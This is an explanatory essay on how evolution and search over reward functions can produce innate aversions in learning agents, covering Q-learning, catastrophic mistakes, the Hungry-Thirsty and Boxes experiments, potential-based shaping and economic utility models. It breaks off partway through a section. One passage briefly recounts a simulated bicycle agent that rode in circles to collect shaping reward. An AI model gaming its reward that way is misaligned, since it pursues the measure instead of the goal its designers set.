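# Evolved innate aversions and the optimal reward problem

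## Why can a learner not find out for itself what will kill it?

An innate aversion is an inherited tendency to find something bad before experiencing any harm from it. Rats dislike the smell of fox urine, and mice respond defensively to a shape looming overhead, even if they have never met the predator (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning*). Biologists explain such aversions by natural selection. Computer scientists came to the subject through programs that learn from reward and punishment. Somebody has to specify what counts as reward for such a program, but an automatic search can do this instead by trying many reward rules on many simulated lives and keeping the rules under which those lives went best. Finding the best reward rule for a given learner is called the optimal reward problem.

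Both lines of work face the same problem, which is that an animal or program that learns by trial and error cannot learn from an error that kills it. Its knowledge of deadly things therefore has to come from somewhere other than its own mistakes.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. For example, a young rat might live in a field with grain in the open and better grain under a hedge, where a fox hunts. The rat's state is roughly its situation as far as it can sense it, including where it is, how hungry it is and what it smells. Its actions include taking a step, eating and freezing. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, whatever form that rule takes in the brain. After each action the rat receives a reward, which is a single positive or negative number, and it learns by changing its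 policy to get more reward over the long run. Nobody tells the rat which action was right, so it has to try them out. It even has to try some that look poor, because an untried action might be better than the familiar ones.

Most reward comes late. Ten steps across bare soil pay nothing until the rat reaches the grain. Many learners therefore keep a value function, a learned prediction of how much future reward will follow from a given point. One standard method is Q-learning, the method that Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave to their simulated animals. It holds a prediction Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s and corrects that prediction after each step:

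new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state) ]

Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. Suppose α is 0.1, all predictions start at zero, a meal in the open is worth 1, and nothing after the meal matters. The first meal raises the prediction for eating there from 0 to 0.1, and the tenth brings it to about 0.65. The last step before the grain brings no reward itself, but its prediction also rises because it leads to a state with a good prediction. The same then happens to the step before it, and after enough meals the whole path looks attractive.

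Psychologists would call the taste of the grain a primary reward, meaning one that evolution has wired in. The sight of the path is a secondary reward, a prediction the rat has learned during its life that has come to act as a reward itself. The inherited part is the rat's reward function, the rule that turns what it senses into the number it learns to maximise.

An animal's reward signals all arise inside its own nervous system, although many textbook diagrams show reward coming from the environment. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis distinguish an object such as food from the reward signal it produces, which also depends on how full the animal is. The same grain produces a strong signal in a hungry rat and a weak one in a rat that has just eaten. Likewise, a fox is worth minus 100 only to a rat whose nervous system gives it that value. The reward function is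 therefore part of the animal, like its teeth, and can differ from one rat to the next and pass to offspring.

### When the error ends the trial

Suppose the rat now tries feeding at the hedge, where a meal is worth 2 but the fox kills the rat on one visit in five. Unlike real rats, this one has no inherited dislike of foxes. Four safe visits each raise its prediction for feeding there, which reaches about 0.69. On the fifth visit, the fox comes. If the rat's brain registered the attack as minus 100 and the update still ran, the prediction would drop to about minus 9.4, more than enough to keep a rat out in the open for a long time. But the dead rat makes no later choices for the update to affect.

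A rat that dies cannot learn from its death, and a rat that survives underestimates the danger because none of its own visits to the hedge has been fatal. Its experience therefore biases it towards the hedge. At these odds, about one rat in ten survives ten visits, and that rat values the hedge more highly than any other rat in the field does.

A catastrophe is an event that ends a lifetime or does irreversible harm, so the individual cannot learn from it. Many dangers are milder. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) describes a small simulation in which an agent on a three-by-three grid must find food, avoid poison and keep its battery level near 60. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the agent's chance of surviving that step. Poison halves that chance, which lowers the reward by about 0.69, while a battery level of 40 lowers it by 0.4. An agent that acted at random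 survived no more than about 25 steps. The learning agent came to survive much longer, and in tests it ate a median of zero poisonous objects.

That is partly a counterexample. The agent could learn from poison because the reward tracked risk, so an agent that ate the poison and survived still took the penalty. (Certain death would have a reward of minus infinity, which Yoshida's formula avoids by assuming that some chance of survival always remains.) A wild rat that is bitten by a fox and escapes can learn in the same way, but only because bites hurt, which is a rule it inherits. Yoshida suggests that the survival probabilities might likewise come from evolution. The simulated agent also kept everything it had learned when it died and began the next episode, which no animal can do, and its training ran through thousands of deaths.

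Computer experiments usually allow restarts of this kind, and a learner can need a great many of them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) estimated that a standard deep reinforcement learning agent of that period, which kept its predictions in a large neural network, made on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training. Even that many mistakes did not always teach an agent to avoid catastrophe. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action, and afterwards the agent received a penalty for each catastrophe but nobody stopped it. Its catastrophe rate fell to a low level but stayed above zero. Another agent had already mastered the video game Pong, but the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

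*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) attributes such relapses to forgetting. Once a learner is good at avoiding a danger, it stops collecting examples of it. Newer lessons then overwrite the old ones in its network, and it has to experience the catastrophe again to relearn the lesson. The paper also introduces the danger state, from which a catastrophe is within reach. Its example is a car, which cannot be parked one second and underwater the next. If the agent can sense a state in between while there is still time to turn back, it has a warning cue. For the rat, the smell of fox near the hedge would be such a cue.

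A theorem in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) suggests that a cleverer method of exploring would not solve this problem, at least for a learner that starts with no idea what sort of world it is in. The theorem covers agents whose performance is guaranteed, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, to eventually approach the best still possible from the situation they have reached. Such an agent can never quite stop testing alternatives, since one of them might turn out to be better. If the world keeps offering recognisable occasions on which some course of action would destroy the agent with a probability of at least ε, the agent will take that course again and again, and its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε) to the power n. With ε at one per cent, its chance of surviving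 500 attempts is below one per cent.

The theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. For a creature in the real world, Cohen and colleagues count that inability as incapacitation; a caged rat, for example, cannot walk to the hedge. The proof needs one assumption about the world, that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found such a course could stop exploring. The optimality guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent in a trap with no exit still meets it, since nothing better is available from there.

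This result concerns infinite time, so it cannot be used to predict how long a particular rat will survive. It applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and may not hold for an agent that starts with some possibilities already ruled out. Much of the field avoids the question by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues instead have a mentor do the exploring, and their agent consults the mentor less and less as it learns. Parents play this role for some young animals, but a mentor's knowledge of what is fatal must also have come from somewhere.

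### Two searches, one inside the other

Protection from a fatal mistake can come from the deaths of others. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes groups of artificial agents that share a store of forbidden actions. When one agent makes a catastrophic mistake, the store records it and the whole group learns never to repeat it, though one agent still has to make the mistake first. Natural selection does something similar, more crudely and without a shared store. Suppose the rats in the field differ a little in their inherited reward functions, and a few happen to find the smell of fox unpleasant. Those rats stay away from the hedge, more of them live to breed, and the next generation contains more rats like them. The aversion spreads because the rats that die leave fewer offspring, even though no rat has learned anything from a death.

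Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. The outer loop, evolution, changes what newborns inherit, and the inner loop, learning within a lifetime, changes what an individual does with it. Simulations can copy this structure directly. In *What if eye...?*, a study of how vision evolves, an evolutionary algorithm generates an agent's inherited design, reinforcement learning trains the agent on a visual task, and its performance guides the next round of designs.

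Inner learning uses reward, which arrives step by step. The outer search selects reward functions by fitness, a single score for a whole life, such as the number of offspring or, in a simulation, the amount of food eaten. A rat cannot observe its own fitness, and its reward function need not resemble fitness. Smelling a fox does not reduce the rat's number of offspring, but a reward function that makes the smell unpleasant may raise the number it can expect to have. Singh and colleagues therefore define the optimal reward problem as finding the reward function that yields the highest expected fitness over a range of environments, without specifying what that function looks like.

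Death also ends the inner learner's data, so the learner cannot learn from dying. The outer search treats the death as a low score, which is as usable as any other score provided that some other animal with a slightly different inheritance did better.

Singh and colleagues expect the outer search to capture regularities that hold across all of a species' environments, and inner learning to capture those peculiar to one of them. Foxes eat rats in every field, so a rat can inherit an aversion to foxes, but it has to learn which side of its own field the hedge is on. The genome is also too small to specify every connection in the brain, so inheritance has to consist of fairly general rules. Zador puts the human genome's capacity at about one gigabyte and estimates that a full list of the brain's connections would take at least a million times more.

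An inherited rule, where one is available, has an advantage over even the fastest learning because it can work from birth. Zador compares a species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth with another that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the two perform equally well as adults, the first will outcompete the second, partly because more of its young survive that month.

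### Three ways of never having met a danger

A newborn rat has never met anything. That bare fact covers three quite different situations, and they differ in what happened to other rats.

The first is an ancestral danger. This rat has never met a fox, but its parents' generation and many generations before them have. Foxes killed some of those rats and not others, partly because of differences in what the rats had inherited.

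Very few lineages have met any given rare danger. For example, a flood might reach one burrow in a thousand, once in several centuries, after the sound of the stream changes. An inborn dislike of that sound would help a rat facing the flood, but hardly any rats ever face one. For the rest, the dislike is useless or even harmful, since it may keep them from water.

Other dangers are new to every lineage, such as the first poisoned bait a farmer puts down in a field. No rat has ever left more or fewer offspring because of how it responded to that bait, so selection cannot have produced an aversion specifically to it. If a newborn rat avoids the bait anyway, the reason must be that it resembles something else, perhaps a bitter plant that harmed the rat's ancestors. Much the same is true of an old danger that kills every animal within reach, whatever the animal does, because the survivors' inherited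 traits did not help them survive it.

The newborn has no relevant experience in any of the three situations, so a method that learns only within a lifetime cannot tell them apart. An outer search has more information with which to prepare a newborn, but only where inherited differences have already affected fitness.

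## What is the optimal reward problem, and why is the best reward often not fitness?

The simplest reward function a rat could inherit would reward fitness directly, giving one unit of reward at the birth of each pup and none at any other time. The rat would be indifferent to the smell of a fox, and even to its bite, because neither event carries any reward. It would also have very little to learn from. It would forage and hide for weeks before its first reward, and would then have to work out which of its thousands of actions had helped.

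In simulations, Singh and colleagues found that some other reward function could leave such an animal with more offspring than one that rewards offspring directly, often by a wide margin. This happens because of the learner's weaknesses.

### The definition

Let A be a lifetime learner, with its learning method and all its settings. R is the set of reward functions that this learner could have, and P gives the probability of being born into each possible environment M. A history h is the full record of what one individual sensed and did during its life, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. In a longer treatment, written with Jonathan Sorg, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function in a way that comes to this:

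r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the right. A learner with reward function r lives in an environment M, and its life receives a score. The same r in the same M can produce many different lives, because the world and the learner both behave partly at random, so the inner E averages the score over those lives. The outer E then averages over the environments the learner might have been born into. The optimal reward function r* is the member of R with the highest resulting average. Reward affects the score only through what it makes the learner do.

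R has to include the fitness-based reward, which is equal to fitness itself. Because r* yields the highest expected fitness of any reward in R, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fitness-based reward.

The guarantee concerns only an average, so r* may do worse than the fitness-based reward in some fields, especially unusual ones that have little weight in P. The average advantage may be large, small or zero. The guarantee also holds only for the true optimum, which experimenters can rarely compute. They use the best reward function they find, and need simulations to learn how much it gains over the fitness-based reward.

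### An aversion to thirst

One of those simulations, the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, takes place on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations vary between lifetimes but stay fixed within each one. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness, so its fitness over a lifetime of 75,000 steps is effectively the number of meals it eats.

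Drinking does not itself add to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at every step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. An agent that stays beside the food will soon be unable to eat.

The learner used Q-learning and could sense its position, hunger and thirst. A candidate reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates. They judged each one by its performance at the best of several learning rates and exploration rates, so that unsuitable settings would not count against it.

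These were the winning values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty. The bottom row, oddly, gives a higher reward when a meal leaves the agent thirsty, but only about one meal in ten does, and the researchers left those cases out of their analysis. Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst in a hungry agent. Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller.

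The likely reason is how much a drink is worth compared with a meal. With a penalty of 0.04 per step and a drink that lasts ten steps, drinking is worth about 0.4 to the agent, somewhat less than a meal. That makes water attractive before the agent has learned that water leads to food. If the penalty were ten times larger, a drink would be worth about 4, or about eight meals, and the agent would have good reason to stay near the water. Some candidate rewards in the experiment had this effect. Their agents were thirsty much less often than the winner's, but they did not eat enough.

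There were two kinds of fitness-based reward. One rewarded meals and gave zero for everything else, and it did very badly. The other could also give a small negative reward for every step without a meal, which probably helped by making the agent explore. The agent's predictions all start close to zero, so it rates an action that has just brought a reward of −0.01 below one it has never tried.

The thirst penalty is an innate aversion, produced by a search whose score has no term for water. The agent still has to learn where the water is in its own world, and it learned policies that took it back and forth between the two corners.

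Thirst does not kill agents in this experiment. Every agent lives for the full 75,000 steps, and one without the aversion can still learn from its failed attempts to eat that it needs to drink. The experiment therefore shows that a search for fitness can produce an aversion to something that is not part of the fitness measure, and that this aversion improves the performance of an agent that could have managed without it. It does not test dangers that kill an agent before it can learn to avoid them. The experimenters also decided in advance that reward could depend on thirst. If they had left thirst out of the candidate rewards, the search could not have found an aversion to it, however much that aversion would have improved fitness.

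### Practice before there is anything to eat

A companion experiment, called Boxes, uses the same kind of grid but replaces the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food, but once the agent opens the box, the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals eaten, and the researchers tried 54,000 reward functions.

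In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so agents could not gain fitness during that time. The best reward function in the second version usually gave hunger a value of −0.05, but raised it to −0.01 when a box was half open. This made opening boxes mildly pleasant, so the agents spent the first half of their lives doing it. When food appeared, they began eating at nearly their full rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward were only starting to learn.

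They also developed worse habits. Most of them waited beside one box for it to close, whereas the winners ran between the two boxes and ate from both. As with thirst, the rewards had to be carefully balanced. Under some reward functions, agents kept the boxes open even more often than the winners did but neglected to eat.

An agent in the first half of this experiment has never encountered food, but its reward function already prepares it for food. The search found this reward function by testing slightly different ones in other simulated agents, which lived through both halves. Singh and colleagues note that the later events could also have been harmful, but they did not run that version.

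### Why a perfect learner would not need it

Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for any reward if the world does not change, the agent can sense everything relevant, and it has unlimited time. Under those conditions, a fitness-based reward would produce the fittest possible behaviour, and a thirst penalty would be unnecessary. Other rewards can therefore only do better when at least one of those conditions fails. Sorg (2011) builds a general argument on this in *The Optimal Reward Problem*. He describes a human designer whose preferences take the place of fitness, but the mathematics is the same.

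If a designer could use any rule for turning an agent's history into its next action, the best rule would already achieve the highest possible expected fitness, and no change of reward could improve on it. Real designers choose from a smaller set because computers are finite. The best agent in that set may fall short of the maximum when it pursues fitness directly, and a different reward can then make up some of the difference. Sorg calls such an agent bounded, and his thesis consists largely of experiments on agents with different bounds.

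The best reward function can depend on how long an agent has to learn. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, a worm is worth 0.04 in fitness and a fish is worth 1.0, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do this takes around 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward function separately for lives of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. In lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, an agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it, and the best reward function made eating fish very unpleasant. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, it made fish pleasant and worms unpleasant, so that the agent would not eat its own bait. Agents with fitness-based rewards did not switch to fishing until lives reached about 40,000 steps.

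So the search can produce a strong aversion to the best food available. An animal's dislike may mark either something that killed its ancestors or something harmless, even valuable, that a short-lived learner does better to leave alone. The lifespan at which the best reward starts to favour fish also depends on the learner. It rose when Sorg made his agents take more random actions, which made it harder to carry a worm without eating it.

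The best reward can also differ from fitness when an agent can't plan far ahead. In another of Sorg's worlds, a worm sits at the end of one of three corridors, and when a bird eats it, a new one appears in a different corridor. The bird can see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, every plan looks equally worthless. The best reward functions added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently, which kept it moving through the corridors until a worm came within planning range.

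Sorg found that the bonus was useless at a planning depth of zero, because an agent that does not plan ignores its reward and moves at random. The bonus helped a good deal at depths between zero and eight, and at some of them it was worth at least as much as two extra steps of planning. It stopped helping at a depth of exactly eight, and a worm in this world is effectively never more than eight steps away.

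Poor memory has still larger effects. Suppose the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but sees the worm only when standing on it, and cannot remember which corridors it has just checked. Its internal model predicts food wherever it has found food before. Singh and colleagues report that with a fitness-based reward, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function, which put far more weight on novelty than on eating, raised the average to 408.7. The bird's model was no more accurate, but the reward for novelty outweighed its false predictions of food.

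Sorg also studied agents whose models were wrong about one place. In his Dark Room, two neighbouring squares look identical to the agent, so it cannot tell how far through the room it is. An agent with a fitness-based reward keeps going in and coming out on the same side. In Windy World, a fan blows the agent back from a short cut in a way that its model cannot represent. Sorg let the reward in both worlds depend on the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, and the best reward function in each world penalised these errors heavily. He compares this to anxiety. The table gives the average number of worms per 1,000 steps in his longer runs.

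| World and limitation | Random behaviour | Fitness-based reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, poor memory | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 (remembers where it has looked) |
| Dark Room, faulty model | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 (best route that avoids the room) |
| Windy World, faulty model | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 (best route that avoids the fan) |

The reward function found for the Dark Room also worked in Windy World, where it scored 78.2, although nothing in it refers to darkness or wind. Unlike an aversion to one smell, an aversion to being surprised carries over to new places, so it might protect a newborn from a danger no ancestor had met. Its weakness is that the agent must enter the room and mispredict, probably several times, before it has any errors to dislike, though this does no harm if the room only wastes time.

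Sorg's agents come closest to mortal danger in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in which too much exploring can kill the agent permanently. The agent started with beliefs about which worlds were likely, and its reward included a bonus for actions whose results those beliefs left uncertain. Sorg reports that this agent used structured starting knowledge better than agents built on rival approximations. This bonus can only make an agent bolder, so any caution it had must have come from its starting beliefs.

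Sorg's unbounded agent has more than unlimited computing power, because the best possible rule for a given set of environments already has facts about those environments built into it. A newborn rat with an infinitely fast brain but no inherited knowledge would still have no grounds for avoiding its first fox, so ignorance at birth is also a bound. It seems to follow that inherited aversions to lethal things would keep their value even in very capable learners, while an aversion like the one to thirst, which only helps the agent learn faster what it could find out safely, would lose its value as learners improve.

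### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Programmers were adding extra rewards to help agents learn long before anyone defined the optimal reward problem, and the additions often failed to work as intended. Sorg describes how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal. Unless they also punished it for riding away, it rode in circles and collected the reward on every lap.

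In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the discounted change in potential to its reward:

new r = old r + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a sequence of H steps, almost all the added terms cancel, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. The remainder is γ^H × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), which does not depend on the route between them. Because the agent cannot gain by going round in circles, this addition, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged.

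Suppose the hedge has a potential of −10, every other place has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. The rat receives a shaping reward of −9.9 when it steps up to the hedge. If it steps away one move later, it receives 10, which is worth 9.9 after discounting, so the rewards for the visit sum to zero. If it stays forever, it receives 0.1 per step, which also adds up to 9.9 after discounting. Shaping can therefore frighten the rat when it reaches the hedge, but it cannot give the rat a lasting reason to dislike the place.

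For a large class of learners, including Q-learners, shaping has exactly the same effect as starting with different predictions (Sorg credits this result to Wiewiora). A rat with the potential above behaves like a rat that lacks it but was born expecting −10 at the hedge. Singh and colleagues count this as a weakness, because experience gradually erases starting predictions. In the foodless half of Boxes, for example, a shaped liking for boxes would have to survive 10,000 steps without food to be useful. Deadly places may be an exception, because only visits to the hedge can correct the rat's prediction about it, and a rat that expects −10 rarely goes there.

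Sorg proves a further limitation of shaping. Suppose two routes of equal length lead from the burrow to the grain, one passing the hedge and the other crossing open soil. Shaping changes the total reward for both routes by the same amount, because the added terms cancel. An ordinary reward function can penalize the hedge without penalizing the soil. A perfect planner may not need this flexibility, but a planner that looks ahead using a few random samples makes errors all along its imagined routes, and a reward that acts along the whole route can correct more of them. Sorg found that such rewards outperformed shaping in a small maze and in Othello.

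Shaping aims to preserve the best policy, on the assumption that the agent will eventually reach it, whereas the optimal reward problem takes the agent's limits as given. An agent that will never reach the best policy may do better with a reward for something easier.

### The economists' version

Economists encountered the same puzzle. They describe people as maximising utility, a number that measures how much a person values an outcome. Some of them asked why natural selection would have made people value anything other than having descendants, since food, warmth and sex are only means to that end.

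An early answer is that an animal has too few offspring to learn from. If it cared only about descendants, it would have to judge its diet by the handful of offspring it has in a lifetime, and it could not tell whether the diet was good or it had just been lucky. A liking for certain nutrients gives it feedback at every meal. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, attribute this argument to Arthur Robson. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, analyses an animal that must choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. If its utility reflects the rate at which outcomes produce expected offspring, the animal can adapt quickly to whatever the payoffs turn out to be, even with a rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probability. The shortage of observations is worst for fatal dangers, since no individual gets more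 than one.

Samuelson and Swinkels themselves emphasise faulty judgement. In their model, an individual either accepts or rejects an option, such as a risky meal. Accepting changes the individual's probability of success, meaning survival to reproduce, by Δ, and the individual estimates this change as δ. Success has a utility of 1, and accepting has its own utility, y, which selection can adjust. The individual accepts whenever y + δ > 0, but to maximise its fitness it should accept whenever Δ > 0.

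If the individual processes its information flawlessly, the best y is zero, so it should care only about success. Otherwise, barring coincidences, some other y is better. Suppose the rats that have so far survived the hedge overestimate the effect of feeding there on their chances by 15 percentage points. A built-in distaste of y = −0.15 then makes all their decisions correct. If the size of the error varies from case to case, no single y can do that. The best y then depends more on the errors in close calls than on the average error, because a small change in y alters behaviour only where the individual was nearly undecided.

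Samuelson and Swinkels think it is much harder for selection to improve the rat's beliefs than to change its tastes. Mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more or a little less, and selection will keep whichever taste works best. Building in an understanding of vitamin A, and of how it affects health and births, would take a search through a vastly larger space of possible brains.

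They also suggest that people should especially fear dangers they cannot safely evaluate through experience. As an example, Sorg notes that many people stay afraid of a snake even after hearing that it is harmless. This fear can be rational, because if they had been misinformed, they might find out only by being bitten.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, divide the relevant information into two kinds. Some facts stay constant over evolutionary time, for instance that fatty food is valuable. Others are local, such as where today's prey is, and only the individual can observe them. Under certain assumptions about how these combine, Rayo and Robson prove that a simple utility function leads the individual to the action it would choose if it had both kinds of information:

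U = y + α(x, s)

In this formula, y stands for the individual's offspring, x for its action, and s for the long-run facts. The function α is a correction, an extra liking or dislike for particular actions that depends on s. In their examples, the correction carries more weight when the long-run information is precise and the individual's own is vague. For the rat, this would mean a strong inherited dislike of feeding near fox smell, since the link between foxes and death is old and reliable and the rat has no experience of it. The theorem assumes that selection has already built s into the reward. The farmer's poison is new, so s contains no information about it and α cannot include a correction for it.

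The economists mostly model an individual making a single decision with a set of beliefs, while Singh and Sorg model one that learns over its whole life. Both groups agree that an ideal agent could pursue fitness directly, and that inherited likes and dislikes make up for what real agents lack.

### Can the framework explain anything at all?

A sceptic could object that any animal's taste can be declared optimal by imagining ancestral environments and mental limitations under which it would have been useful. The economics gives some grounds for this objection. Samuelson and Swinkels explain why cashews are hard to resist on the table and easy to leave in the pantry, and Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, suggest that people's tendency to overestimate how much their choices will affect their feelings may solve an evolutionary design problem.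 Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objected that Robson's evolutionary scenarios omit ideas from contemporary evolutionary theory that would give a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

Sorg points out that a reward of 0 for doing what a given policy prescribes, and −1 for doing anything else, makes that policy the only optimal one in any environment. So with a wide enough choice of rewards, one can rationalise any behaviour as optimal. The definition of the optimal reward problem also places hardly any restrictions on the learner, the environments or the measure of fitness.

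The objection fails for the simulations because the experimenters fixed all these things before the search began, and the results could have turned out differently. The best thirst penalty, for example, might have been zero. The novelty bonus should have lost its advantage at a planning depth of eight, and it did. Hardly anyone would have guessed that the best reward for a medium-length life punishes eating fish, so it is difficult to dismiss that result as an explanation made up to fit a known outcome.

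For real animals the objection has more force. Nobody has a list of the environments in which rats evolved, or an exact description of how rats learn. Nor does the existence of an optimal reward function mean that selection found it. Singh and colleagues went through thousands of candidates one by one, whereas evolution mostly tries small changes to what is already there. Samuelson and Swinkels have to assume that fitness has a single peak, so that small changes can lead to it. (Other researchers have used gradients and automatic program search in place of enumeration, and as early as 1991 Ackley and Littman let inherited evaluations evolve in a simulated population.)

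An explanation of a particular aversion therefore needs independent evidence about the learner and its past, and it should predict something beyond the aversion. The suggestion about dangers that are unsafe to test could meet that standard. One would compare dangers that killed equally many ancestors but differed in how much a young animal could learn about them without dying. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, the inborn fear should be stronger for dangers where a first mistake is usually fatal.

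## How did early simulations evolve an inner judge of good and bad?

Singh and colleagues wrote out thousands of candidate reward functions and had a computer score each one. Nearly two decades earlier, Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had relied on mutation and natural selection instead of a scoring program. They wanted to know whether anything could learn with natural selection as the only feedback, so they built a small world of plants, predators and simulated animals. Animals that ate enough reproduced, and those that starved or met too many predators died. Offspring inherited their parents' sense of good and bad, with a few mutations.

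### Two inherited networks

Each agent's genome described two very simple neural networks. Each network multiplied everything the agent sensed by weights, added up the results and turned the total into an output. The action network chose a move, and the evaluation network produced a single number for how good the agent's present situation was.

The genome fixed the evaluation weights for life, but it set only the starting values of the action weights, which learning could then change. At every time step the agent compared its current evaluation with the previous one:

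r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

The learning rule made the last move more likely in similar circumstances if the evaluation had risen, and less likely if it had fallen. Offspring inherited the weights their parents were born with, apart from mutations, but nothing their parents had learned.

Harrington, Awa and colleagues explain in *Robot Coverage Control by Evolved Neuromodulation* that agents in such a complex and open-ended world need this kind of estimated reward. Their own cleaning robot does not need one, because the dirt it picks up can serve as its reward.

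Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and published no code, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world with their own settings in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in their version sees up to four squares in each compass direction. A carnivore four squares away produces a signal of 0.5, which rises in equal steps to 1 when the carnivore is on the next square.

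Suppose an agent inherits an evaluation weight of −3 for a carnivore to the east, and a carnivore is three squares away in that direction. A step east raises the signal from about 0.67 to 0.83, which lowers the weighted total by 0.5. Because the evaluation falls, the agent becomes less likely to take that step again, even though the carnivore has not yet hurt it. With a weight of +3, the same step would have counted as a success, and the agent would have started learning to approach carnivores. Experience cannot change the weight, so only selection can correct a harmful one.

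The formula for r looks like potential-based shaping without a discount, with the evaluation as the potential. But the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply here, because shaping is added to another reward and these agents have no other reward. They also do not add up future rewards, since the learning rule uses only the change in the evaluation after the latest move. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's rule uses only the direction of that change, so three small rises followed by one large fall count as three successes and one failure.

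A Q-learning rat can learn that a path is bad because of where it leads, but an agent that judges each move by its immediate effect can learn this only if its evaluation network already responds to something on the path. To keep the agent away from a fatal place, the inherited weights must therefore make the network evaluate the warning cue itself as bad.

### Learning, evolution, both or neither

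The rebuilt world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares. An agent can store up to 100 units of energy. Each move uses 0.3 units, and a plant supplies 100. Reproduction uses 50 units and requires a store of at least 60. Carnivores notice agents up to six squares away, two squares farther than the agents can see. A tree hides an agent from carnivores, but the agent cannot move again until it climbs down.

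In this version at least, one carnivore attack takes away a tenth of an agent's full health, the same as walking into a wall. A healthy agent can therefore survive several attacks, much as a rat can escape after a bite. Because the agent senses its own health, an evaluation network that gives health a positive weight lets it learn from the first attack.

Ackley and Littman compared agents that combined learning and evolution with agents that had only one, agents with fixed random weights, and agents that moved at random. Learning and evolution together did better than either alone at producing populations that lasted to the end of the simulation. Ackley and Littman reported no measure of variation and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo repeated the comparison with 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

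| Agents | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Trials with survivors at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Evolution and learning combined again came first, and learning alone again outlasted evolution alone. But evolution alone did worse than moving at random, probably because 2,000 steps allow too few generations for selection to have much effect. Learning helped even without evolution, when the agents' evaluations of plants and carnivores could have been no better than chance. Perhaps any change of behaviour helps an agent that would otherwise keep walking into the same wall. Inheritance added about 60 steps to what agents achieved by learning alone, but the experiment did not separate the effect of better evaluations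 from that of better starting actions.

The design of the agents made a larger difference. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested agents that used short lists of adjustable if-then rules instead of neural networks. With learning alone, these populations lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than populations of neural agents that had both learning and evolution.

### One population's long life and extinction

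Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit to see whether its success would last. It survived for a very long time and then died out. They connected its long survival with the Baldwin effect and its extinction with a process they called shielding.

The Baldwin effect appeared in how agents came to approach food. At first, they had to learn during their lives to approach plants. Agents born with action weights that took them towards plants had a head start, so ordinary selection favoured those weights, and in time newborns approached plants without learning to.

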